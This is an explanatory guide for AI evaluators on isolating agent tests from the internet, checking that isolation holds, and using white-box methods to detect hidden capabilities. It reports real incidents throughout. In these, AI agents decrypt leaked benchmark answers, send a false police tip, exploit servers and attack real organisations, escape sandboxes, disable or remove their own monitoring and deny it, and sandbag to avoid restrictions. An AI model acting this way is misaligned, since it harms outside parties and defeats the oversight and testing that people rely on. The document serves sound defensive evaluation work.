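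More capable agents can deliberately seek out a test's answers. OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions designed to need persistent searching. OpenAI encrypted the published answers, but the key is in the same public file, so the encryption mainly keeps them out of ordinary search results. Blockchain News' *claude opus 4 6 browsecomp findings* (2026) relays a March 2026 post in which Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking this test, then found the answers online and decrypted them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that some models have broken into outside systems during training to look for answers.

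*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the live web with about 100,000 saved documents and keeps 830 of the BrowseComp questions. People checked that the collection contained the documents needed to answer each question. The researchers also added documents that seem relevant but don't give the answer. With the BM25 keyword search engine, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly, while Search-R1, a small open model trained to search, answered 3.9%. With a search engine based on the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, GPT-5's score rose to 70.1% and it used fewer searches.

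That gain of 14.2 points came entirely from the search engine. On the live web, comparing two companies' agents usually means comparing their search engines too, and an outsider can't separate the two effects. With a fixed collection, a tester can change either the agent or the search engine while keeping the other the same. However, the 70.1% score doesn't predict how well GPT-5 would do online, because the researchers built the collection around the questions, so relevant pages make up a much larger share of it than of the real web.

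Memorised answers remain a problem with a frozen collection, especially for newer models trained on pages from after the collection's date. Running the same questions in four ways helps to locate the source of a score:

| Run | What the agent receives | What its score measures |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | Only the question | What the model already knows, including memorised answers |
| Evidence supplied | The question and the right pages | Whether it can also read the pages and reason from them |
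| Frozen search | The local search engine and collection | Whether it can also find the right pages |
| Live search | The real web | All of this, along with fresher pages and possibly leaked answers |

If an agent scored 20%, 90%, 60% and 75% in these runs, it would be reading well but failing to find pages it needed. The extra 15 points from live search might come from a better search engine, newer information or leaked answers. The tester would have to read the transcripts to find out which.

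### What models do when search is missing

Some testers remove search without replacing it, either to see what the model can do alone or because the product will run offline. The model then has only the information in its weights and its prompt. In *FreshLLMs* (2023), Vu, Iyyer and colleagues found that models of every size struggled with questions about fast-changing facts. Newer models face the same difficulty because their weights are also fixed.

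A model may also reject the correct date. TechCrunch reported in November 2025 that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had told an early copy of Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles as proof, it called them fake. It accepted the date and apologised only after Karpathy switched on the search tool, which he had forgotten to do. This is one conversation, but it shows why a tester should put the date in the system prompt and check that the model uses it.

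Inventing a tool result is a more serious fault, because it can look like success. Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025), at the research non-profit Transluce, report in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. It once said it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that earlier models made up information when a browsing tool was unreliable. While training GPT-5, the company disabled tools or made them return errors, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task.

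A tester can detect invented results by comparing the agent's claims with the harness's log of tool calls. Testing the agent both without a search tool and with one that returns an error is useful, because models may handle the two cases differently. The scoring should also distinguish a model that reports it can't check something from one that presents old information as current.

When a tool fails, some agents look for another way into the system behind it. During an Anthropic evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. According to Search Engine Journal, the model found a script that would return any file on the server, used it to read the script's own source code, and discovered a flaw in that code. It then exploited the flaw to run commands on the university's machine and finish its calculation.

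### The changes of October 2026

Anthropic disclosed that case on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incidents into four kinds: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting round restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September.

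In one routine test on the live web, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen pages when it reached one about an unsolved homicide. It submitted a tip to the Philadelphia police, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not cover forms. The police department's system marked the tip as spam. Haiku sent the tip on 18 July, but Anthropic's monitoring missed it, and the company did not discover it until 28 September. On a saved copy of the page, the same mistake would have given a useful test result without sending a false tip to the police.

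Anthropic had already cut off live internet access for some evaluations, and it has now done so for all its internal ones. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. In the company's tests, its new tools for detecting unsafe web actions blocked all the reported cases, though they may still miss new ones. Anthropic's scores from before and after the change may not be directly comparable, because tests with live search and tests with saved pages measure somewhat different things.

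OpenAI's policy, set out on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, mainly concerns training. It replaces the web with what OpenAI calls an "offline world". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes this as indexed and cached web material that lets agents practise browsing without touching live sites. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", which leaves room for some online tests.

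OpenAI's offline environment existed before the announcement. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says a model found a way out of this environment on 20 September through a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then paused its frontier training and resumed it on 1 October. Its rule against live internet access in frontier training was still in force on 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI plans to keep the rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company did not explain what those safeguards would be.

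A model trained in a local copy of the internet might learn to submit forms freely if doing so never has consequences there. A test in the same copy would be unlikely to reveal this habit, so testers would do better to build their own environment than to reuse the one from training.

### Objections to testing on copies

Copies go out of date. This hardly matters when comparing two models on the same tasks, as long as the system clock matches the date of the pages. It matters much more when testing an assistant that will summarise the news. Refreshing the pages is easy to automate, but somebody then has to check that every question still has the same answer. Testers who refresh a collection should also keep the old version, so that they can run an old model on both and measure how much of a change in scores comes from the pages.

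Isolation can also be burdensome. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. InfoCom reports that he doubted the safety benefits would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. Adler was talking about physically air-gapping whole data centres, so a tester with one server and a folder of saved pages doesn't face the same burden. OpenAI did not fully isolate its data centres either. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

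In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer described the difficulty in more practical terms. Training requires many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments that use them. The engineer complained that nearly every post he wrote drew five to ten comments telling him to unplug the models. He still thought the problem was tractable, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

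Missing packages and pages can also make an offline score understate an agent's ability. Testers can reduce this effect by logging every request that the local copy couldn't fulfil, adding the pages and packages that agents requested most often, and running the test again. They should publish the share of requests that still failed. Missing resources probably explain little of the result if that share is 2%, but they could explain most of it if the share is 30%.

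The people and organisations behind a website are harder to reproduce. A copy of the university's analysis tool would probably not have included the flawed script, so an offline test would probably have missed what Mythos Preview did. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser. It used them to query the map's server directly for data normally available only for a fee. A simplified copy of the map would not have included the tokens or the fee.

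An agent's behaviour can also depend on whether it believes a target is real. In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in July, the models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left them connected. Mint reports that one unreleased model stopped its attack when it identified the target as a real organisation. If the target had been a copy, that restraint might never have appeared, since an agent that takes everything for a simulation may behave worse than it would towards real people.

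The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet during a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incident, which the institute reported on 4 August. The model was intentionally running without its cyber safeguards. The institute found no resulting harm and said the model had not escaped its sandbox, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The model had misused access that it was meant to have. Because the safeguards were off, the incident is better evidence about the model's tendencies than about the product that customers use.

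Some setups fall between a sealed copy and an open connection. A tester can add realistic strangers, fees and security flaws to the copy, or ask the owners of a few real sites for permission to test there. The harness can also let an agent read live pages but block and record any attempt to submit a form, send a message or spend money. Blocking these actions would have stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police while still showing that Haiku tried to send it. This method is less reliable against an agent that looks for security flaws, because some sites carry out commands in response to what looks like an ordinary page request.

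## Checking that the test is really cut off

An agent in a local copy of the internet may still be able to reach the real one, either because someone left a connection open or because the agent finds a flaw that nobody knew about. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI discovered that agents had reached the internet from environments that were supposed to be offline, and one case went unnoticed for about seven months. A tester therefore has to check that a test is offline before each run and throughout it.

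### The evaluations at Irregular

Irregular builds cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic used them on Claude models before release, without the filters in its released products, to measure the models' full abilities. It told Claude in the prompt that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

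In four cases Claude went on to attack real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) adds a fourth, which happened in January.

| Model | Runs | Effect on outside organisations | How the model described its targets |
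|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Took control of a machine, collected credentials and read one person's details | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company's database holding several hundred rows of real data; in one run, deleted a user's account | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | A simulated internet |
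| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's systems | A simulated internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as Irregular's fictional target. Irregular normally checks for such matches and blamed "human oversight" for missing this one, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. The package that Mythos 5 published was available for about an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 affected systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware, so ordinary users were probably not harmed.

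In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 had described 72% of its tool results as part of a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same results one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% to be from real systems. The model could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but it interpreted them differently in the middle of the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also calls the models reckless because they kept pursuing the flag when this could do harm.

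Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three in the July report, stopped once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic later reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns, so its stopping in the original run may have been luck.

### Reconciling the counts

Anthropic's July report covers 141,006 runs and reports three incidents and six runs in which Claude attacked someone. Its September report mentions 481 million transcripts, four incidents and seven such runs. The numbers are consistent, but they come from three separate searches.

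The July search looked at evaluation runs in which Claude might have had internet access. The four runs by Opus 4.7 all hit the same company, so Anthropic counted them as one incident. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a set of connected runs that its first search had missed, including the January run by Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic already knew about all four when it began this search, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that finding them required the larger scan. A rate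 such as "four in 481 million" would be misleading because most of the transcripts did not come from tests like Irregular's.

The count of four incidents is Anthropic's alone. Semafor reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations during tests at Irregular. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not give a total. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario, according to a commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity news site. But Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. The two companies may mean different things by "scenario", but outsiders can't check this without Irregular's setup records.

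### Two failures at OpenAI

The Irregular tests had an open connection from the start. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the agents broke out of a closed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then attacked Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to start its own review two days later. SC Media's commentary reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, and that the agents also affected four accounts on other outside services.

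A simple connection test might have missed the problem in that environment, because the route to the internet opened only after an agent had attacked part of it. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it has redesigned its network controls so that one compromised component does not by itself give access to the internet.

OpenAI's September case was mainly a failure to stop a run in time. On 20 September, an agent found a way out of OpenAI's offline training environment and used it to ask a public chatbot questions. According to Clubic, a French technology site, OpenAI's monitoring raised a top-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first reply, and a reviewer acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The run then continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Business Standard's *OpenAI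 pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether it needed stopping at all.

OpenAI had published a rule for such alerts a month earlier. The safety, security and research teams had 30 minutes to show that an alert was false, and otherwise were expected to pause the activity. Counting from the reviewer's acknowledgement, the run should have stopped within 30 minutes, but it lasted roughly two hours longer.

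The chatbot questions did much less damage than the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI's safety argument for the run relied on the agent being unable to reach the internet and on monitoring detecting it if it did. The agent did reach the internet, and although monitoring detected this, the detection didn't end the run.

### Checks before and during a run

Anthropic now asks the organisations that test its unreleased models to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. This check would probably have prevented the Irregular incidents. One way to check is to run a short program inside the environment that tries to contact an outside server belonging to the tester. The program should try web requests, address lookups, email and package downloads. The tester should run it on every machine the agent might reach, because in some of Irregular's exercises the open connection was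 on machines that Claude was supposed to break into. Every attempt should fail, and the outside server should record no contact. The tester should then confirm that the program succeeds on a connected computer, because a mistyped address could make an open environment look sealed.

Inference programs and harnesses can make connections of their own, for example to check for updates or report usage. A tester can find these connections by recording network traffic while the software is running but before the agent starts work.

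Reading transcripts is a poor substitute for testing the connection. In July, Anthropic found attacks in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

The firewall should block every outgoing connection except those on a short list of approved ones. If it blocks only known dangers, an agent can use any route the tester forgot. Blocking by default addresses both the Irregular cases and OpenAI's September case. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have stopped the September agent. The approved list needs an entry for the API if the model runs on a provider's servers, but it can be empty if the model runs on the tester's own machines.

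Fictional companies need names that match no real domain. Such a name would have protected the company that Opus 4.7 attacked. Willison (2026), a software developer, records on his blog that an OpenAI model exploited a real website after a similar coincidence at Irregular. Internet standards reserve endings such as ".test" and ".invalid" that never lead to a public site. These are the safest choice, but they may make the exercise look artificial. Testers can instead register a believable name and keep it unused. An unregistered name is not safe, since an agent with an internet connection could claim it. Mythos 5 published its malicious package under an unregistered name that the exercise mentioned.

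Live passwords and access keys should also stay out of the environment. Mythos 5 reached the real internet with credentials it found inside the exercise. A tester can search the files for anything that looks like a key, replace it with a fake one and cancel the original. If the agent needs a paid API, the key should be stored on another machine that adds it to each request, so the agent never sees it.

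The task must also be possible, and the agent needs a way to give up. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that it then tried to end the exercise eight times, but the command didn't work. The internal research model lost its target because the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. Anthropic reran that model from shortly after the shutdown and offered it a working command to end a broken task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns every time.

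None of these checks would have found the unknown flaw in the Hugging Face case. To find such flaws, Anthropic recommends asking the model under test to try to escape before the real evaluation starts, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. The model should be told to stop and report if it succeeds. This can find some flaws but can't prove there are none, and a small tester may lack the resources for a long search.

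### Run records and stop rules

When someone discovers a fault in a test environment, the tester needs to know which earlier runs used it. SC Media's commentary recommends a dated record of each run with:

- the version of the environment and harness
- the network rules actually in force
- the list of targets
- the model and its safeguards
- whether other customers shared the environment
- where to find the logs

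The result of the connection test belongs there too. If the tester also stores a hash of the configuration, a simple search for a faulty configuration's hash will find every run that used it. Anthropic could not do this for its January incident.

The commentary also suggests that anyone who hires an outside evaluator should have a contractual right to be told about faults found during another customer's tests. This would have mattered at Irregular, where three competing developers had the same kind of problem.

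A stop rule should leave little to interpret. For a test that is meant to be offline, the rule could be that any outgoing connection ends the run, without waiting for a person to decide whether it was harmful. The tester should deliberately trigger the rule before the evaluation, since OpenAI's automatic stop failed when it was needed in the September run. One named person on each shift should have the authority to halt the run without asking anyone. OpenAI gave the duty of stopping the run to three teams, which may make it easier for each to wait for the others.

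The stop rule should depend more on network traffic than on the agent's explanations. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after a run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The monitor should also run where the agent can't alter it. Clubic reports that in early October, one OpenAI agent switched off alerts to the security team during a programming task, and another removed its own monitoring and then denied doing so. OpenAI said both had treated ordinary programming instructions as permission.

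OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. A local tester can do much of the job with less computing, because any outgoing connection from a sealed environment is suspicious and a firewall can detect it.

### Choosing a level of isolation

Isolation depends partly on how hard it is for an agent to break out of its sandbox and partly on which network connections exist. A stronger sandbox could have helped at OpenAI in July, but it would not have prevented the Irregular incidents, because the connection was already open.

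| Level | Protection | Cost | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container without a network | Separates programs, but they share the host's operating system, so a flaw there may let an agent out | Free software and a little setup | Very small |
| Virtual machine without a network | Has its own operating system, so an agent needs a flaw in the layer beneath it | Free or cheap software; extra memory | Slightly slower; graphics chips can be awkward to set up |
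| Separate computer behind a firewall that blocks by default | An agent that breaks out reaches one machine and still faces the firewall | A second machine and someone to maintain the rules | Remote work remains possible; each new connection needs approval |
| Air-gapped room | No network link to the outside; people carry data in and out | A secure room, duplicate equipment and staff time | Testers work on site and check every disk |
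| Sealed room with one-way data transfer | Hardware lets data pass in one direction only | Specialist equipment and software | Quicker than carrying disks one way; no replies can come back |

A container without a network is usually enough for a local chat model that answers a list of questions and has no tools. If the tester asks an agent with its safeguards off to attack computers, a separate machine is a sensible minimum. Relying on virtual machines alone is risky, since Engadget reports that agents testing OpenAI's defences found ways out of several. Those agents had an unusual advantage: according to Clubic, they could read the infrastructure's source code and used hundreds of billions of tokens. OpenAI's agents also passed a secret between two sandboxes on one server, although the sandboxes shared no files or network. Tests that must not influence each other may therefore need separate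 hardware.

A one-way link that only carries data into the test environment lets testers add packages and saved web pages, but they have to bring the results out another way. A link that only carries data out makes it easy to collect results, but an agent might send something harmful through it, though it would get no reply and so could not explore an outside system step by step.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends one-way links and strict internal partitions for buildings that protect AI models from theft by hostile states. The design requires fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND proposes it for national security and emergency response, and most testers would find it far too restrictive.

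Strong isolation can also make a cybersecurity test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Irregular argued in its post-mortem that controlled access is sometimes essential for this reason, although Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off the models it tests from the internet entirely. A tester who needs live access should choose it deliberately, monitor it, and say so in the prompt.

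### When the prompt is wrong about the network

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent would attack a stranger's computer. An agent that attacks a target it knows is real has failed the test. But if the tester has wrongly told the agent that everything is simulated, an attack may be an honest mistake. The log shows the same actions in both cases, so the false statement makes the result hard to interpret. Anthropic needed weeks of further experiments to tell the two explanations apart in its own cases, and still isn't certain about Mythos 5.

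In those experiments, Anthropic edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there. When it added evidence of a real internet at a point shortly before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, much the same as without the added evidence. It stopped trying to publish the package by that route only when Anthropic added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

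Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real. When given more evidence of this, it still acted on the site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without it. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and a direct prohibition in the prompt cut it to zero. This suggests that Opus 4.7 was mainly mistaken about what it was permitted to do. The original test could not have revealed this because its prompt didn't say which systems were in bounds.

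The false statement can also distort capability scores. Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to publish its package on the real internet. Failing to find the flag in such a run is weak evidence of how well the model would have done in a sealed exercise, so the tester should exclude and repeat the run.

Repeating a test in a simulation only partly fixes the measurement. Anthropic built a simulated version in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so their rates may not predict how they would treat real targets. The rates are probably also higher than an ordinary test would produce, because the program running the simulation was set up to provoke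 bad behaviour.

Anthropic now recommends giving the agent instructions about the network instead of making claims about it. "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone leaves a connection open, but "You should not access the internet" still applies. An agent that then goes online has broken a rule, which makes its behavior much easier to score. But the instruction can't replace the firewall. In another set of reruns, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted systems was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

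## Tests that need the weights

Most of the tests described so far rely on a model's answers. A tester who has the weights can also change the model, by training it further or editing its weights directly, and can read its internal activity (its activations). An ordinary API allows neither. These methods are most useful when the answers may mislead because the model is hiding an ability, behaves differently in tests, or has a hidden trigger that none of the test questions contain.

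### The argument for deeper access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued for white-box access at a time when, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading commercial models relied mainly on black-box access. They started from the fact that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ prompts of just 20 tokens, so an auditor can try only a tiny fraction. White-box access provides gradients, which show how a slight change in each part of the input would alter the output. A program can use them to search for prompts that make a model fail, which is usually faster than trial and error.

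Activations can also provide evidence that answers can't. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare its answers to users who say they are liberal or conservative, but other wordings might give different results. It would be better evidence that the model doesn't pander if no classifier could tell from the activations which politics the user had mentioned. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting activations are still imperfect.

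Tlaie and Farrell (2025) made a similar case for outside assessors in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, comparing black-box testing to biology without a microscope. They argue that a model's behaviour varies with how a company deploys it, while its internal workings can reveal harmful abilities whatever the deployment. This seems too optimistic about how well anyone can read those workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, and notes that it works on any kind of model and gives results that reflect how the system behaves in practice. However, those results cover only the prompts the auditor tried, and the auditor has to guess how the system would respond to others.

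Auditors can run these tests without having the weights on their own machines. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights. When they wrote, OpenAI was already selling further training of GPT-3.5 through an API. Auditors could also develop their code on a mock model and then submit it to run on the real one. The difficulty is deciding which results may leave the server, since some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct the model.

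The depth of access therefore matters more than where the model runs. An auditor with a sufficiently flexible remote connection could do all of the tests below, while someone running a model on a locked phone can do none of them. Where the model runs still matters for the auditor's independence.

### Further training as a stress test

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so a test of the released version may reveal little about what a determined user could get from it. Testers therefore often use further training, or fine-tuning, as a form of elicitation.

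Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, saving several versions of each, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or activations. To rate the unlearning, they used

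$$S = \frac{(K - K') - (U - U')}{K - K_{\text{guess}}},$$

where $K$ and $K'$ are the scores on a multiple-choice test of the hazardous knowledge before and after unlearning, $U$ and $U'$ are scores for general usefulness, and $K_{\text{guess}}$ is the score from guessing. A perfect method would score 1. The best one, representation rerouting, cut the hazardous score from 0.70 to 0.26 and usefulness by only 0.01, so it scored $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45$, or 0.96.

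These are the hazardous-knowledge scores for the original and four of the unlearned models:

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who tried only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting worked almost perfectly, but fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge within 16 training steps. Only TAR resisted fine-tuning well, but it damaged the model so badly that the model had trouble writing fluently.

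Fine-tuning might have retaught the models the material instead of recovering it. Recovery is more likely, because the training was very short and the original model gained only one point from fine-tuning. A model that had never learned the material would have been a better control.

The results also matter for models that people can reach only through prompts. The better of two types of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private prompt attack that most of the authors had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A tester can therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve, though the five exceptions show that it is not an upper limit. All 65 models came from one 8-billion-parameter model, and other models may behave differently.

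OpenAI made a much larger effort to estimate the worst case before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise and computing worth millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI trained one version to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's general abilities. OpenAI then trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

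The biology version scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and scored one point higher on that one. On four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, its average score was about the same as o3's. Much of the improvement came from no longer refusing and from using a web browser. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained model did better than human experts.

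The gains in cybersecurity were small. Scores on professional-level hacking exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and other elicitation methods added at most four percentage points. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues note that the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. They attribute most failures to poor planning and clumsy tool use. Together with Che and colleagues' results, this suggests that fine-tuning uncovers suppressed abilities much more easily than it creates new ones.

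OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open models, and released it. The company was judging its own product, but it did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it probably underestimated them, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. However, the training data was fairly small and the tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. The worst-case estimate also dates from 2025, and although the weights have not changed since, it may become too low if training methods and tools improve.

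### Adding noise to expose underperformance

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. A developer could train a model to do this to avoid restrictions, or the behavior might emerge in training. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) look for sandbagging by adding random numbers to a model's weights. This noise normally makes a model worse, but if the model is sandbagging, the noise may disrupt whatever causes the sandbagging before it damages the model's ability, and the score goes up.

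The tester draws a random number for each weight from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, adds it, and runs the benchmark. Tice and colleagues raised $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and repeated this five times with new random numbers. Their measure is

$$\varphi = \frac{m}{b},$$

where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score with it. They tested models that had been told to do badly, and "password-locked" models, whose training makes them do badly unless the prompt contains a password. On a maths benchmark, a password-locked DeepSeek model had an average $\varphi$ of 5.0 without the password and 1.0 with it. A simple classifier based on $\varphi$ was right 96.2% of the time on models that had played no part in fitting it.

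In a more realistic case, the researchers told Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion parameters, to do its best on 30 maths problems. It then read a planted developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved 66.6% of the problems and wrote in one answer that it would give a wrong result to protect its deployment. Two noisy versions solved all 30, and neither mentioned the note's incentives in its written reasoning. This is the study's only example of a model that underperformed without being told to.

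Some of the larger ratios are less impressive than they look. One of the Phi-3 models reached a $\varphi$ of 10.3 on school science questions after a prompt told it to get most of them wrong. The best possible score is 100%, so its score without noise was at most 9.7%. If each question had four options, random guessing would score 25%, so noise that stopped the model from following the prompt and left it guessing would give a ratio of at least 2.6. A tester should check that the noisy model scores higher than random guessing would. The maths results don't have this problem, because those questions aren't multiple choice.

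Choosing the best of about 500 noisy runs also means that some high scores are due to luck. An ordinary Llama 8B reached 1.14 on the maths benchmark, while the same model reached only 1.18 on the test of hazardous knowledge when instructed to underperform. Choosing the noise level on one half of the questions and scoring the model on the other half would reduce this problem. If one benchmark run takes ten minutes on eight GPUs that together cost $24 an hour, 500 runs cost $2,000.

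### A contest between auditors and hidden sandbaggers

Researchers running tests like these usually know in advance which models are sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, and a team of auditors had to work out which were underperforming. The red team could also give harmless models odd habits that might arouse suspicion. The auditors had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and read activations, then another 80 hours in which they could also train the models.

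| Model | What the red team did | Sandbagging | Auditors' suspicion before training access | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama to imitate an 8-billion one unless it saw a password | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Trained the same Llama to do badly only on hacking tasks | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Trained it to overuse double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Trained it to switch languages while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
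| Yew | Padded the 8-billion Llama with layers that did nothing | No | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors judged only Oak correctly. They wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like that model's, and nothing in its transcripts revealed the imitation. Prompting was no more reliable, because unrelated text sometimes raised a harmless model's score as much as a sandbagging model's.

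The auditors also used probes, which are simple formulas that classify a model's activations. They fitted the probes to the difference between a model's activations when it was told to be honest and when it was told to be dishonest. Cedar's scores were clearly high on many tasks, so the probes had detected something the transcripts did not show. But double negatives also raised the scores of Baobab, a harmless model, and the auditors did not trust the method enough to rely on it.

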